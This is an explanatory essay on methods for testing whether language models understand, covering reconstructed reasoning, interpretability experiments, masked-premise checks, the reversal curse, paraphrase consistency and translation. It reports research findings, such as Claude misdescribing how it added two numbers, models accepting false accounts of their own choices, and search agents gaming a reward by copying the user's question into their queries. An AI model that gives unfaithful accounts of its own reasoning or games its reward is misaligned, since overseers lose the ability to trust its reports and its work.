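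### Reasons rebuilt after the fact

Companies often hide their models' thinking text, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct this text in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on questions paired with the visible responses and thinking text of DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models. Given only a new question and a model's visible response, Qwen3-4B then wrote a train of thought that might have led to that response.

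To test whether the reconstructed reasoning resembled the original, the researchers had another model compare two reconstructions for the same problem. One was based on a response from the model that produced the original reasoning, and the other on a different model's response with the same final answer. For MiMo, a model family that Qwen3-4B had not trained on, the judge picked the reconstruction from MiMo's own response about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also applied the method to GPT-5.6-Luna, whose reasoning is hidden. A small student model trained on the reconstructed reasoning scored 8.93 percentage points higher on school mathematics problems than one trained on the visible responses alone.

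Shen and colleagues caution that a better student doesn't prove they recovered the original reasoning. Visible responses to mathematical problems also tend to include some working, so Qwen3-4B often had more than a bare answer to work from. But it had no part in producing the answers it explained, and its explanations were still good enough to learn from. If a system that did none of the original work can write a plausible account of it, plausibility is very weak evidence that a model's account of its own work is true.

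*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that models that can see a finished response tend to justify it rather than work the problem out. Telling them to ignore the response made this worse, apparently because they had to keep track of what to avoid. Having them first outline the reasoning without the response's content helped. A model that is asked "why?" after it has answered is in much the same position, since it can see its finished answer.

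### Changing an intermediate fact

Researchers can test whether a premise helped to produce an answer by changing the premise inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model's computation with features that people can interpret, and used it to trace which features contributed to an answer. They then tested the results by altering those features in Claude itself.

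The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Researchers traced the model's computation, and the results suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found using a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The original answer therefore depended partly on the step from Dallas to Texas, though the researchers also saw signs of a shortcut that skipped it.

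Nobody asked the model for its reasons in that experiment, but in another it gave them without being asked. The prompt described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. So although Claude gave its explanation after its answer, the explanation named something that had helped to produce the answer.

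The same model failed a much simpler test. As described earlier, it adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add separately. This would account for the medical case too. Doctors also give preeclampsia as the reason for the question about eyesight, so Claude could have given the right reason by imitating them, without any access to its own workings. Its stated reasons would then be accurate whenever it happens to work the way people say they do.

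These results are selected successes from a single model released in 2024. The team got satisfying insight from tracing about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, the tracing captured only a small part of the computation. Nobody can yet check most stated premises this way.

### People misreport their reasons too

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choice by differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes this study and later work on "choice blindness". Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked for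 their reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps and otherwise confidently explained a choice they had not made.

Wu repeated the swap with 50 people who were comparing pairs of chatbot responses. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a passage about the planet Venus and then praised its replacement, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

In a version for fifteen models, the experimenter told each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and asked why. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models seem to do better than people, although they could reread their earlier choice and the reasons for it, and the people couldn't. When the first reply gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models got significantly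 worse, while six still caught nearly every false report.

A model may even report a choice that nobody made. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options and later had them name their choice. The text before the answer was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own, and the answers were spread across all ten options. When the researchers wrote a choice into the context first, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could keep to a choice once there was one.

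The people in the stocking study were wrong about why they chose a pair, but their mistake gave no reason to doubt that they knew what stockings were. Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 is likewise poor evidence that it doesn't understand addition. The reports are still false, though, and if both people and models often misreport their reasons, we should trust such reports less from either. We also have other grounds for thinking that people understand stockings, whereas a model's stated reasons are often the main evidence that it understands anything.

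Whether a reason needs to have produced the answer depends on what someone wants the reason for. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before she proves it. The proof didn't produce her belief, but it shows that she understands why the theorem is true. Carrying the 1 does give 95, so Claude's explanation still counts toward understanding if giving reasons is part of understanding, but it counts for very little if the internal process decides. Gemini's two arguments about the salt flat do little to show understanding on either view, because they can't both be good reasons, whatever produced them.

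An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what decided her case, and a good argument for refusing her doesn't show that. A bank can test this more easily with a model than with a loan officer, because it can give the model the same application with one sentence changed as often as it likes, while the officer would remember the first version.

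## Whether a model can work back from its answer to a missing premise

A bank can change one sentence in a loan application to check whether that premise affects the model's answer. In a masked-premise test, researchers instead keep the answer, hide a premise and ask the model to work out what it was.

Suppose a palace had 295 visitors one day and 317 the next, and the question is how many more came on the second day. The answer is 22. An experimenter then replaces 317 with X, tells the model that the answer is 22, and asks for X. The model should add 22 to 295 and get 317. The problem still contains the words "how many more", which usually call for subtraction in school exercises. A model that had learned only to subtract in response to those words would take 22 from 295 and answer 273.

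Arithmetic suits the test because a single missing number usually has only one possible value, whereas a paperclip could be metal for several reasons.

### Counting recoveries

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, used this test to choose among a model's answers. They sampled five answers to each problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The model combined the question and each answer into a statement, such as "22 more visitors came than the day before". The researchers then hid each number in the problem in turn, had the model try ten times to recover it, and kept the answer that let the model recover the hidden numbers most often.

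The researchers hid every number because some numbers don't affect the answer. One problem gives Dana's hours on Friday, Saturday and Sunday and her hourly pay, and asks how much she earned at the weekend. Given the right answer, $169, the model recovered her Saturday hours eight times out of ten. It never recovered her Friday hours, which can't be worked out because they don't affect her weekend earnings.

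The method raised accuracy over taking a single answer from 60.8% to 65.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 91.0% to 93.4% on SingleEq, an easier set. Some of this gain may come from having five answers to choose from. When Weng and colleagues added the test to self-consistency, which already picks the most common of several answers, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. For questions about dates and common sense, they asked the model whether all the statements were true together, much like Entailer's self-query, which raised accuracy by about one point at most.

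Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, left the wording of the problem alone and added a sentence that supplies the answer and asks for X. They also combined the recoveries with the ordinary vote among sampled answers:

P(answer) ∝ *F*^α × *B*^(1 − α)

*F* is the share of ordinary samples that gave this answer, and *B* is the answer's share of all successful recoveries. The team set α to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight, so an answer needs some support from both.

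In one example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Only 16 of 40 samples gave the right answer, 21, while the other 24 gave 23, which is the middle number. The researchers then hid the 69 and asked the model to work it out from each answer. Given 21, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts, but given 23 it got 75 every time, because 23, 25 and 27 add up to 75. The combined score is √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, for 21 and almost zero for 23, so the method selects 21 even though most samples gave 23.

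The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematical problems, using the better of the two prompts that the team tried.

| Model | Ordinary vote | Method of Weng and colleagues | Forward and backward combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 83.2% | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.0% | 83.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The combined method beat the ordinary vote by 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3 points on the three models. The older method did worse than the vote on all three, although Weng and colleagues had found a slight improvement on the models they tested. These three models are all old, and the combined method's gain was already very small on the best of them.

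The test also separates right answers from wrong ones less sharply than the odd-number example suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that models recovered a hidden number about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one. By the formula used earlier for understanding, one recovery would raise the probability that an answer is right from 0.5 to only about 0.67. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the ordinary vote failed on 294 problems for which at least one sample was right. The combined method reduced that number to 240, so the test still failed to pick out the right answer on most of these problems.

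Both teams also put worked examples of backward problems in the prompt. These examples showed the model that it should reverse the subtraction, so its successes are weaker evidence of understanding than they would be without the examples.

### How a wrong answer can pass

Suppose the model misreads the palace problem as asking how many people came over the two days, and answers 612. The experimenter hides 317, supplies 612 and asks for X. If the model misreads this question the same way, it solves X + 295 = 612, gets 317 and passes. If it reads the question correctly this time, it solves X − 295 = 612 and gets 907, which doesn't match the original 317, so the test detects the error.

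The arithmetic in the first case is correct, and 317 follows from 612 on the mistaken reading. The test can therefore detect a misreading only if the model might read the two questions differently. A calculation error is easier to catch. If the model had understood the problem but answered 32, it would have recovered 327.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems like this one, misreads 20 of them, and makes no other mistakes. If it doesn't repeat any of those misreadings in the backward question, the test rejects all 20 wrong answers. If it repeats 15 of them, 95 answers pass but only 80 are right, so passing raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to just 84%. Asking ten times won't help if the misreading is a stable error, one that the model repeats when the question is reworded or the answer is resampled.

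The wrong answer may even make the model more likely to repeat the misreading. If the experimenter hides 295 instead of 317, the correct reading of the question gives 317 − X = 612, so X would have to be −295. A model that rejects −295 because a palace can't have a negative number of visitors may read the question as being about the total instead.

Something like this may have happened in a problem from Jiang and colleagues about Joan, who finds 15 dimes in one pocket and 4 in another. The expected answer is 1.9, in dollars, but 190 scored slightly higher on the backward test, by 0.57 to 0.43. This is unsurprising, because 190 is the right number of cents, and a model that reads it that way can easily recover the 4 dimes. The lead for 1.9 in the ordinary vote was large enough to keep it as the final answer.

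A model can also fail in the opposite way, by answering the original question correctly and then misreading the backward one. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a machine makes 6 shirts a minute, ran for 5 minutes yesterday and X minutes today, and made 72 shirts today. X is 12, but the model included yesterday's 30 shirts in the 72 and answered 7, so the check counted against an original answer that was correct.

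The phrasing of the backward question affects how independent the two readings are. Jiang and colleagues repeat the original wording, so any wording that misled the model the first time is still there. Weng and colleagues have the model rewrite the question as a statement, which gives it another chance to interpret the question correctly. But a model that has misread the palace problem might write "612 visitors came in total". The backward question is then about a total, so the wrong answer will pass if the arithmetic is right.

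A tester could instead hide the relation between the numbers by showing a model only the working, "317 + 295 = 612", and asking what question about the palace it answers. The model should reply that the question is how many people came altogether, and comparing this with the original question will reveal the mistake. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier method, RCoT, that works roughly like this. It rebuilds parts of the problem from the answer and checks them for factual conflicts with the original. They criticise it as complicated and prone to error, and their simpler method did better on most of the problem sets where they could compare the two. But RCoT checks for the kind of error that recovering a number can miss.

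### Leakage

A masked-premise test is invalid if the remaining text reveals the hidden premise. Suppose the experimenter hides 317 in the problem but shows the model its whole answer, "22 more, because 317 is 22 more than 295". The model can then copy 317 from the answer. This is called leakage, and it is a greater risk when the answer is a sentence or an explanation than when it is a bare number.

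The choices a tester offers can also give away the missing premise. Jiang and colleagues extended their method to a word puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of "Whitney Erika Tj Benito" to make "yajo". They hid "Erika", supplied an answer and asked whether the missing word was "Erika" or "Dqhjz". An answer with "a" as its second letter is meant to point to "Erika", but a model could choose "Erika" without looking at the answer, because "Dqhjz" obviously isn't a name. If it did that for every candidate answer, the test would support all of them equally. The method improved accuracy on this puzzle by only 1.2 points over the ordinary vote.

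In *Cycle-Consistent Search*, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) dealt with leakage in a different setting. They trained search agents, which are models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. Developers normally reward such an agent when its answer matches a known correct one. An and colleagues had no correct answers to use, so they gave the record of each search to a second model, asked it to reconstruct the user's question, and rewarded the agent according to how close the reconstruction was. They reasoned that the question should be recoverable from a search that gathered the right information.

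An agent can defeat this scheme by typing the user's question into the search engine. One question asks which pianist born in 1954 composed *Wenji*. The agent searched for exactly those words and found Liu Wenjin, a different composer, born in 1937. The search failed, but anyone could reconstruct the question perfectly from the query. To prevent this, the researchers removed the agent's final answer from the record and replaced names in its queries with labels such as "person" or "place". They left the search results unchanged, so the second model had to find the names there.

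They compared four versions of the record by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each and averaging its accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| What the second model saw | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 56.1% |
| Queries and results | 54.5% |
| Results only | 58.4% |
| Queries with names masked, and results | 60.6% |

The improvement came from masking the names. Removing only the final answer lowered accuracy slightly, although the team had expected the answer to leak information too. Masked queries also worked better than no queries, apparently because the remaining words help the second model infer what the search was for. The best version did about as well as an agent trained with known correct answers, which reached 60.1%.

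These figures measure how useful the reward was for training, not whether the second model understood anything. Some information also still leaks through the masked query. In another example, the question is which of two scientists, George Adomian and Edward Keonjian, lived longer. The agent's query still contains that comparison after the names are masked, so the second model only has to fill in two names from the search results. That may be good enough for training a search agent, but in a test of understanding, the relation between the two people matters most, and here the second model could copy it from the query.

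### Checking in both directions

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that checks an answer against the problem without hiding anything. The backward check tests whether the answer satisfies the conditions in the problem, for instance by substituting it into an equation. The forward check goes through the solution step by step, looking for the first claim that doesn't follow from what came before. The model can use software for exact calculation in both checks. If a check fails, the system revises either the solution or the check itself, and it accepts an answer only when the same solution has passed both checks.

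The two checks should catch different errors. If a problem asks for every number whose square is 4, the answer "2" satisfies the equation and might pass a backward check, but a forward check could reveal that the solution doesn't rule out −2. In a long solution, a forward check can miss a condition that a backward check would test directly.

The team tested the system on 170 competition problems with seven model settings, all versions of DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Of the 1,190 initial answers, 543 were right and 647 were wrong.

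| Check | Final accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Backward only | 54.4% | 119 | 15 |
| Forward only | 61.4% | 210 | 22 |
| Both | 65.7% | 261 | 22 |

Self-Refine, the best existing method in the comparison, reached 52.2%. Using both checks corrected 51 more answers than using the forward check alone and did not turn more correct answers into wrong ones, which is good evidence that the backward check helps.

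It is less clear that forward checking is generally better. Most of its lead comes from GPT-5.4-mini with thinking turned off, which reached 70.6% with the forward check and 29.4% with the backward one. Without that setting, the forward check averages 59.9% and the backward check 58.6%. Each check did better in three of the seven settings, and they tied in the other. In the combined system, backward checks added a net 199 right answers and forward checks added 40, but backward checks always ran first and so had the first chance at the easy corrections.

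The same model wrote the solutions and judged both checks, so a misreading could still pass both. After the checks, 386 of the initially wrong answers were still wrong, though the paper doesn't report how many were misreadings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking turned on scored 88.8% both before and after the checks. Models that reason at length before answering may already do much of this checking themselves, and the study didn't include any of today's leading models.

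### The reversal curse

In all these tests, the prompt contains the rest of the problem. Recovering a fact from the model's weights can be much harder. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on statements about invented people, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The models learned to complete such statements when given the name. But when asked who had directed the film, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

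The team found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time. When given the parent, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. Yet models had little trouble when the statement was in the prompt. If the prompt says who directed a film, a model can name the film when given the director, or the director when given the film.

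The difference comes from how models learn. Training on the sentence about Barrington adjusts the weights to make the film more likely after her name, but doesn't directly make her name more likely after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention heads can find the film's title and copy the name beside it. Similarly, in a printed phone book, it is easy to look up a person's number, but finding out whose number it is means reading the whole book, unless someone has already opened it at the right page.

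Later work suggests that the reversal curse depends on the training text and the form of the question. Golovneva and colleagues reduced it in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. Lin, Fu and colleagues found in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) that models could often answer in the untrained direction when a multiple-choice question showed them both names, but only if the training text had put the name before the description. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models usually handled reversals better when the information was in the prompt than when they had been trained on it. The gap shrank when the inferences a model drew from the prompt were added to its training data. These experiments all used models that are now old. A model that reasons before answering might also avoid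 the problem by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, which combines recall in the easy direction with a simple inference.

The reversal curse isn't a failure of logic in the ordinary sense, because a model that can't recall who directed a film hasn't necessarily drawn a bad inference. A model also shouldn't reverse every sentence containing "is", since "steel is a metal" doesn't imply that every metal is steel.

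A model that fails to supply a premise in a fresh context may still be able to use it. For example, a model asked who directed a certain film may fail because it learned the fact in the other direction, from director to film. The tester can then put the original sentence in the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it could use the premise but couldn't recall it. If it still fails, poor recall can't explain the second failure.

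## Whether an answer survives rewording, and what that shows

A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name her famous son when given her name, because the second question starts from the mother instead of the son. Rewording a question changes it much less than reversing it does. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "What is Tom Cruise's mum called?" mean the same thing, so anyone who understands both should give the same answer.

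In 2021 Elazar and colleagues, who devised the Seinfeld pair described earlier, found that the models of the time often completed the two sentences in such a pair differently. Those models could only fill in a missing word. Today's assistants write whole answers and are right far more often, but wording still affects their answers.

### Steady scores and unsteady answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama models, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen3. They used two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models always output the most probable token, so their answers did not vary by chance.

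GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and a smaller model checked that each implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the question set.

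Average accuracy changed little between the original questions and the paraphrases, usually by 0 to 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. But average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Qwen3-1.7B got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and also 16.9% when the team took its most common result across all the wordings. The two results still differed on 23.1% of the questions. Roughly 6% of the questions went from right to not right, and 6% went the other way. On the rest of the questions where the results differed, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

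These changes in both directions are also evidence against the suspicion that models do well on benchmarks only because they have memorised the published questions. If that were so, rewording should make them do worse. In the majority vote, GPT-4.1 lost 11% of its correct SimpleQA answers but gained 7% of those it had first missed. Since it had missed more than it got right, the two nearly cancelled out.

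A model that is guessing can have the same average accuracy before and after rewording. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven older models which of four kinds of relation a scientific sentence described. Pythia-12B was right on 23.1% of the original sentences and 23.1% of the paraphrases, where guessing would give 25%.

Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model's results conflicted within a set of paraphrases. The highest rates, about 47%, all came from Qwen3 models with four billion parameters or fewer. For GPT-4.1 the rate was 30% on SimpleQA, 21% on TruthfulQA, 15% on GSM8K and 8% on MATH-500. On the factual questions, the team also counted a wrong answer to one wording and no answer to another as a conflict, so a model with conflicting results may not have answered any wording correctly.

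Faulty paraphrases may have caused some of the conflicts on GSM8K. People disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs from that set, which had about eight paraphrases per question. If the faulty ones were spread evenly, nearly half of the questions would have had at least one. But models still gave different results for different wordings under stricter checks, which people agreed with about 98% of the time, so faulty paraphrases can't be the whole explanation.

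Larger Qwen3 models were generally steadier, and reasoning before answering helped on some tasks but not all. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's majority result differed from its original one on 2% of the MATH-500 problems, down from 6%, but on SimpleQA the figure rose from 15% to 21%. Reasoning can help with a badly worded maths problem because the model can work out the answer again, but it can't supply an obscure fact such as a prizewinner's name.

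The study didn't include any of today's leading models, but Gu and Chen's results for GPT-5.4-mini show that the difficulty hasn't disappeared with newer models.

### Right on some wordings, right on every wording

The table compares three ways to count a correct answer.

| Model and question set | Original wording | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
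| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

Faghih and colleagues think the gap reflects a failure of performance rather than competence, meaning that the model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it reliably. They argue that luck can't explain a correct answer to even one wording, because a model asked for the capital of France could name any of thousands of cities.

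This argument works for the capital of France, but it is weaker for questions where a model has only narrowed the answer down. Suppose the model has narrowed the date of an event to ten equally plausible years, and irrelevant details of the wording determine which one it gives. Across nine wordings, it has a 61% chance of giving the right year at least once. Adding more wordings would raise that chance and lower the chance of being right every time, even though the model hadn't changed. So part of the gap between the two depends on how many paraphrases the testers wrote.

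The model may instead have learned several separate links between ways of asking and ways of answering, some right and some wrong, with no single piece of knowledge to retrieve. Similarly, if an office has three phone lists that disagree, a caller may get the right number from one of them, but it would be odd to say that the office knows the number and keeps failing to retrieve it.

Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right, but this is weaker evidence for the first reading when a model also gives many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 declined to answer far less often, so its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. About one in ten of the extra answers was right, a lower rate than before. Qwen3-8B showed much the same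 pattern. GPT-4.1 provides better evidence, since its correct answers rose 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

Teaching a model something new would better distinguish the two readings. If researchers trained it on one wording of an invented fact and it could then answer questions that used other wordings, it would probably have stored something the wordings share. If it could answer only questions close to the sentence it had trained on, it would be more like the office with the phone lists. A tester could also show a model its own conflicting answers and ask which is right, since someone who has briefly forgotten a name usually recognises it when she hears it.

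### Stability as a sign of correctness

If unsteady answers come from weak knowledge, steadiness should help predict which answers are right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this by adding a sentence before the unchanged question. The sentence had to fit the topic without helping with the answer. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before the problem about 317 and 295 visitors to a palace.

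They asked each question 30 times without an added sentence and 30 times with various ones. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, compares the two sets of answers:

C3 = 1 − (distance between the answers without and with the added sentences)

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues used a statistical measure that can also handle long answers, but this example uses a simpler one. If a model answers 22 in 90% of its ordinary replies and 612 in the other 10%, and the added sentences change this to 60% and 40%, then 30% of the replies have changed from 22 to 612, so the distance is 0.3 and the C3 score is 0.7.

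Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a score like this predicts correctness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the score always ranks right answers above wrong ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

The table gives averages for the study's 16 main models, which included several from the Llama and Mistral families.

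| Test | C3 | Self-consistency | Paraphrase consistency | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Long factual answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

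The models' stated confidence barely beat chance. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed was much more useful, and adding an irrelevant sentence improved the prediction a little further. Paraphrasing the question did worse on every test than repeating it. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote their paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning, so a good answer to the new question looked like an inconsistency.

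### Stable errors

On simple arithmetic, a stable answer was usually a right one. In statistics, stability told the researchers almost nothing. A rough calculation shows how stable errors could produce this difference. Suppose that every right answer is fully stable, and that a share *e* of the wrong answers is just as stable. Right answers then tie with that share of the wrong ones and beat all the others, so

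AUROC = (1 − *e*) + *e*/2 = 1 − *e*/2

In this simplified picture, the AUROC of 0.917 in arithmetic means that about 17% of the wrong answers were stable errors (*e* ≈ 0.17), and the AUROC of 0.597 in statistics means that about 81% were (*e* ≈ 0.81). If a model got half the questions right in both subjects, a stable answer would be right 86% of the time in arithmetic and 55% in statistics.

Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that the models consistently got wrong, which they attributed to shared misconceptions. Many people misread what a statistical test shows, so a model could easily have learned the mistake from them. But the multiple-choice format may also have contributed, since a model that habitually picks option C will do so with or without a sentence about tourists. Only the statistics and common-sense questions were multiple-choice, and they had the two lowest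 scores.

A wrong answer that stays the same when the question is reworded can be useful evidence about understanding, even though it doesn't help someone who wants the right answer. Suppose one model answers, however the question is worded, that a magnet attracts a penny because copper is magnetic. Another denies this when the question mentions "pennies" and affirms it when the question mentions "one-cent coins". The first model is always wrong and the second is right half the time. But the second model's answer depends on the wording, while the first model's seems to depend on a false premise about copper, which a teacher would know to correct.

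Not everyone would call this understanding. Hills requires a correct belief about the reason, and the penny doesn't stick, so on her account the first model doesn't understand. Consistency alone also doesn't show that the model represents what the question is about, since a system that standardised the wording and then looked up a reply would be equally consistent. But a stable error does suggest that the model treats differently worded questions as the same question. That is less than knowing how copper and magnets are connected, but a model that can't do it is unlikely to have that knowledge.

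### The same passage in another language

Translation is the most extreme form of rewording because it can replace every word and keep the meaning. The 2024 study *From Form(s) to Meaning* compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions in five languages, using translations the model had made itself. An outside translator's mistake could justify a different answer, but a model ought to treat its own translation as equivalent to the original. GPT-3.5 often didn't. The model is old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

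da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, changed only the language of the evidence. Five models, each from a different laboratory, read an article in one of 18 languages. The question was the same each time, and so was the English answer that the researchers counted as correct. The models also had to answer in English, so poor writing in Quechua, for example, couldn't lower their scores. The test therefore shows how well a model can use premises that it receives in another language.

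On the harder questions, the models' average score fell by 0.078, or about 17%, when they read the article in a language other than English. They did better with languages that have more digital text, though there were exceptions, such as a smaller drop for Swahili than for Portuguese. The overall drop remained for articles published after the models' training data ended, so memory of the English versions probably doesn't explain it.

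Most of the loss appeared as soon as the article was not in English. The score for Portuguese articles was 0.061 lower than for English ones (0.395 against 0.456), even though Portuguese has plenty of digital text. The 16 less well-supported languages scored only 0.016 lower than Portuguese on average.

The scoring method may account for part of this. It measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "postponed the launch", a model that has read the article in English can copy those words and score 1. A model that has read it in Portuguese has to choose its own English words, and if it writes "delayed the launch", it scores only 0.67, although its answer is just as good. This would also explain why the gap was largest on questions that asked for something stated in the text, where copying helps most.

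There is some evidence that the loss is real. People who compared pairs of answers without knowing the language of the article preferred the one from the better-supported language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference. But they agreed poorly about how adequate each answer was, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic scores. So we can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but not its size.

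If a model's answer changes when the question is reworded or translated, that isn't strong evidence against understanding. A chemist who reads English well and Portuguese badly will get less out of a Portuguese paper, but she still understands chemistry. A consistent answer is more informative. A model that draws the same conclusion from an English sentence and its Fon translation can't be relying on a pattern in the English words alone, provided it hasn't seen both versions before.

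### Moore's paradox

A model should give the same answer when only the wording changes, but a different one when the situation changes and the wording stays the same. Few studies test both, but *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does, using a puzzle the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942.

Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since it can be raining without the speaker believing it, and someone else could say so without sounding odd. The usual explanation is that a person who sincerely asserts something presents herself as believing it. In the first half, the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining, and in the second half she says that she doesn't.

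Zheng and colleagues tested four Qwen3.5 models, four K2-Horizon models, three Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning. They asked the models whether remarks by a woman called Robin made sense. Some were like Moore's ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), some were ordinary ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and some were contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models overall accepted the ordinary remarks most often, then the ones like Moore's, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them.

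The researchers then reworded Moore's sentence in three ways and wrote two more versions that separated its halves with harmless material, such as a remark that the back gate is closed too. A model that had only memorised the usual form might have accepted these versions. None of the four model families accepted the new versions more often than the original, although a few individual models did so for some versions.

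Next, they put the same words in a different situation. A teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed," and add a comment. Robin reads it out and adds "but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each remark in the classroom than when Robin simply asserted it.

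| Robin's remark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last remark is a good control because it has the same form as Moore's sentence and Robin says it in the same classroom, but the worksheet doesn't include the claim that it is her turn, so her remark is as absurd as before. Most of the models seem to have tracked which words she was reading out. A surface pattern in sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" would not produce this result.

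### The model as speaker and as listener

The models could have reached these judgements by thinking about what Robin would say in various situations. Listeners often do this. If a friend never complains about food unless it is inedible, and she complains about the soup, we can infer that the soup is inedible. In general, a listener should reason that

P(situation given the remark) ∝ P(situation) × P(remark given the situation)

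If Robin would never make a remark in a certain situation, the second factor is zero, so the remark can't have come from that situation, no matter how common that situation is.

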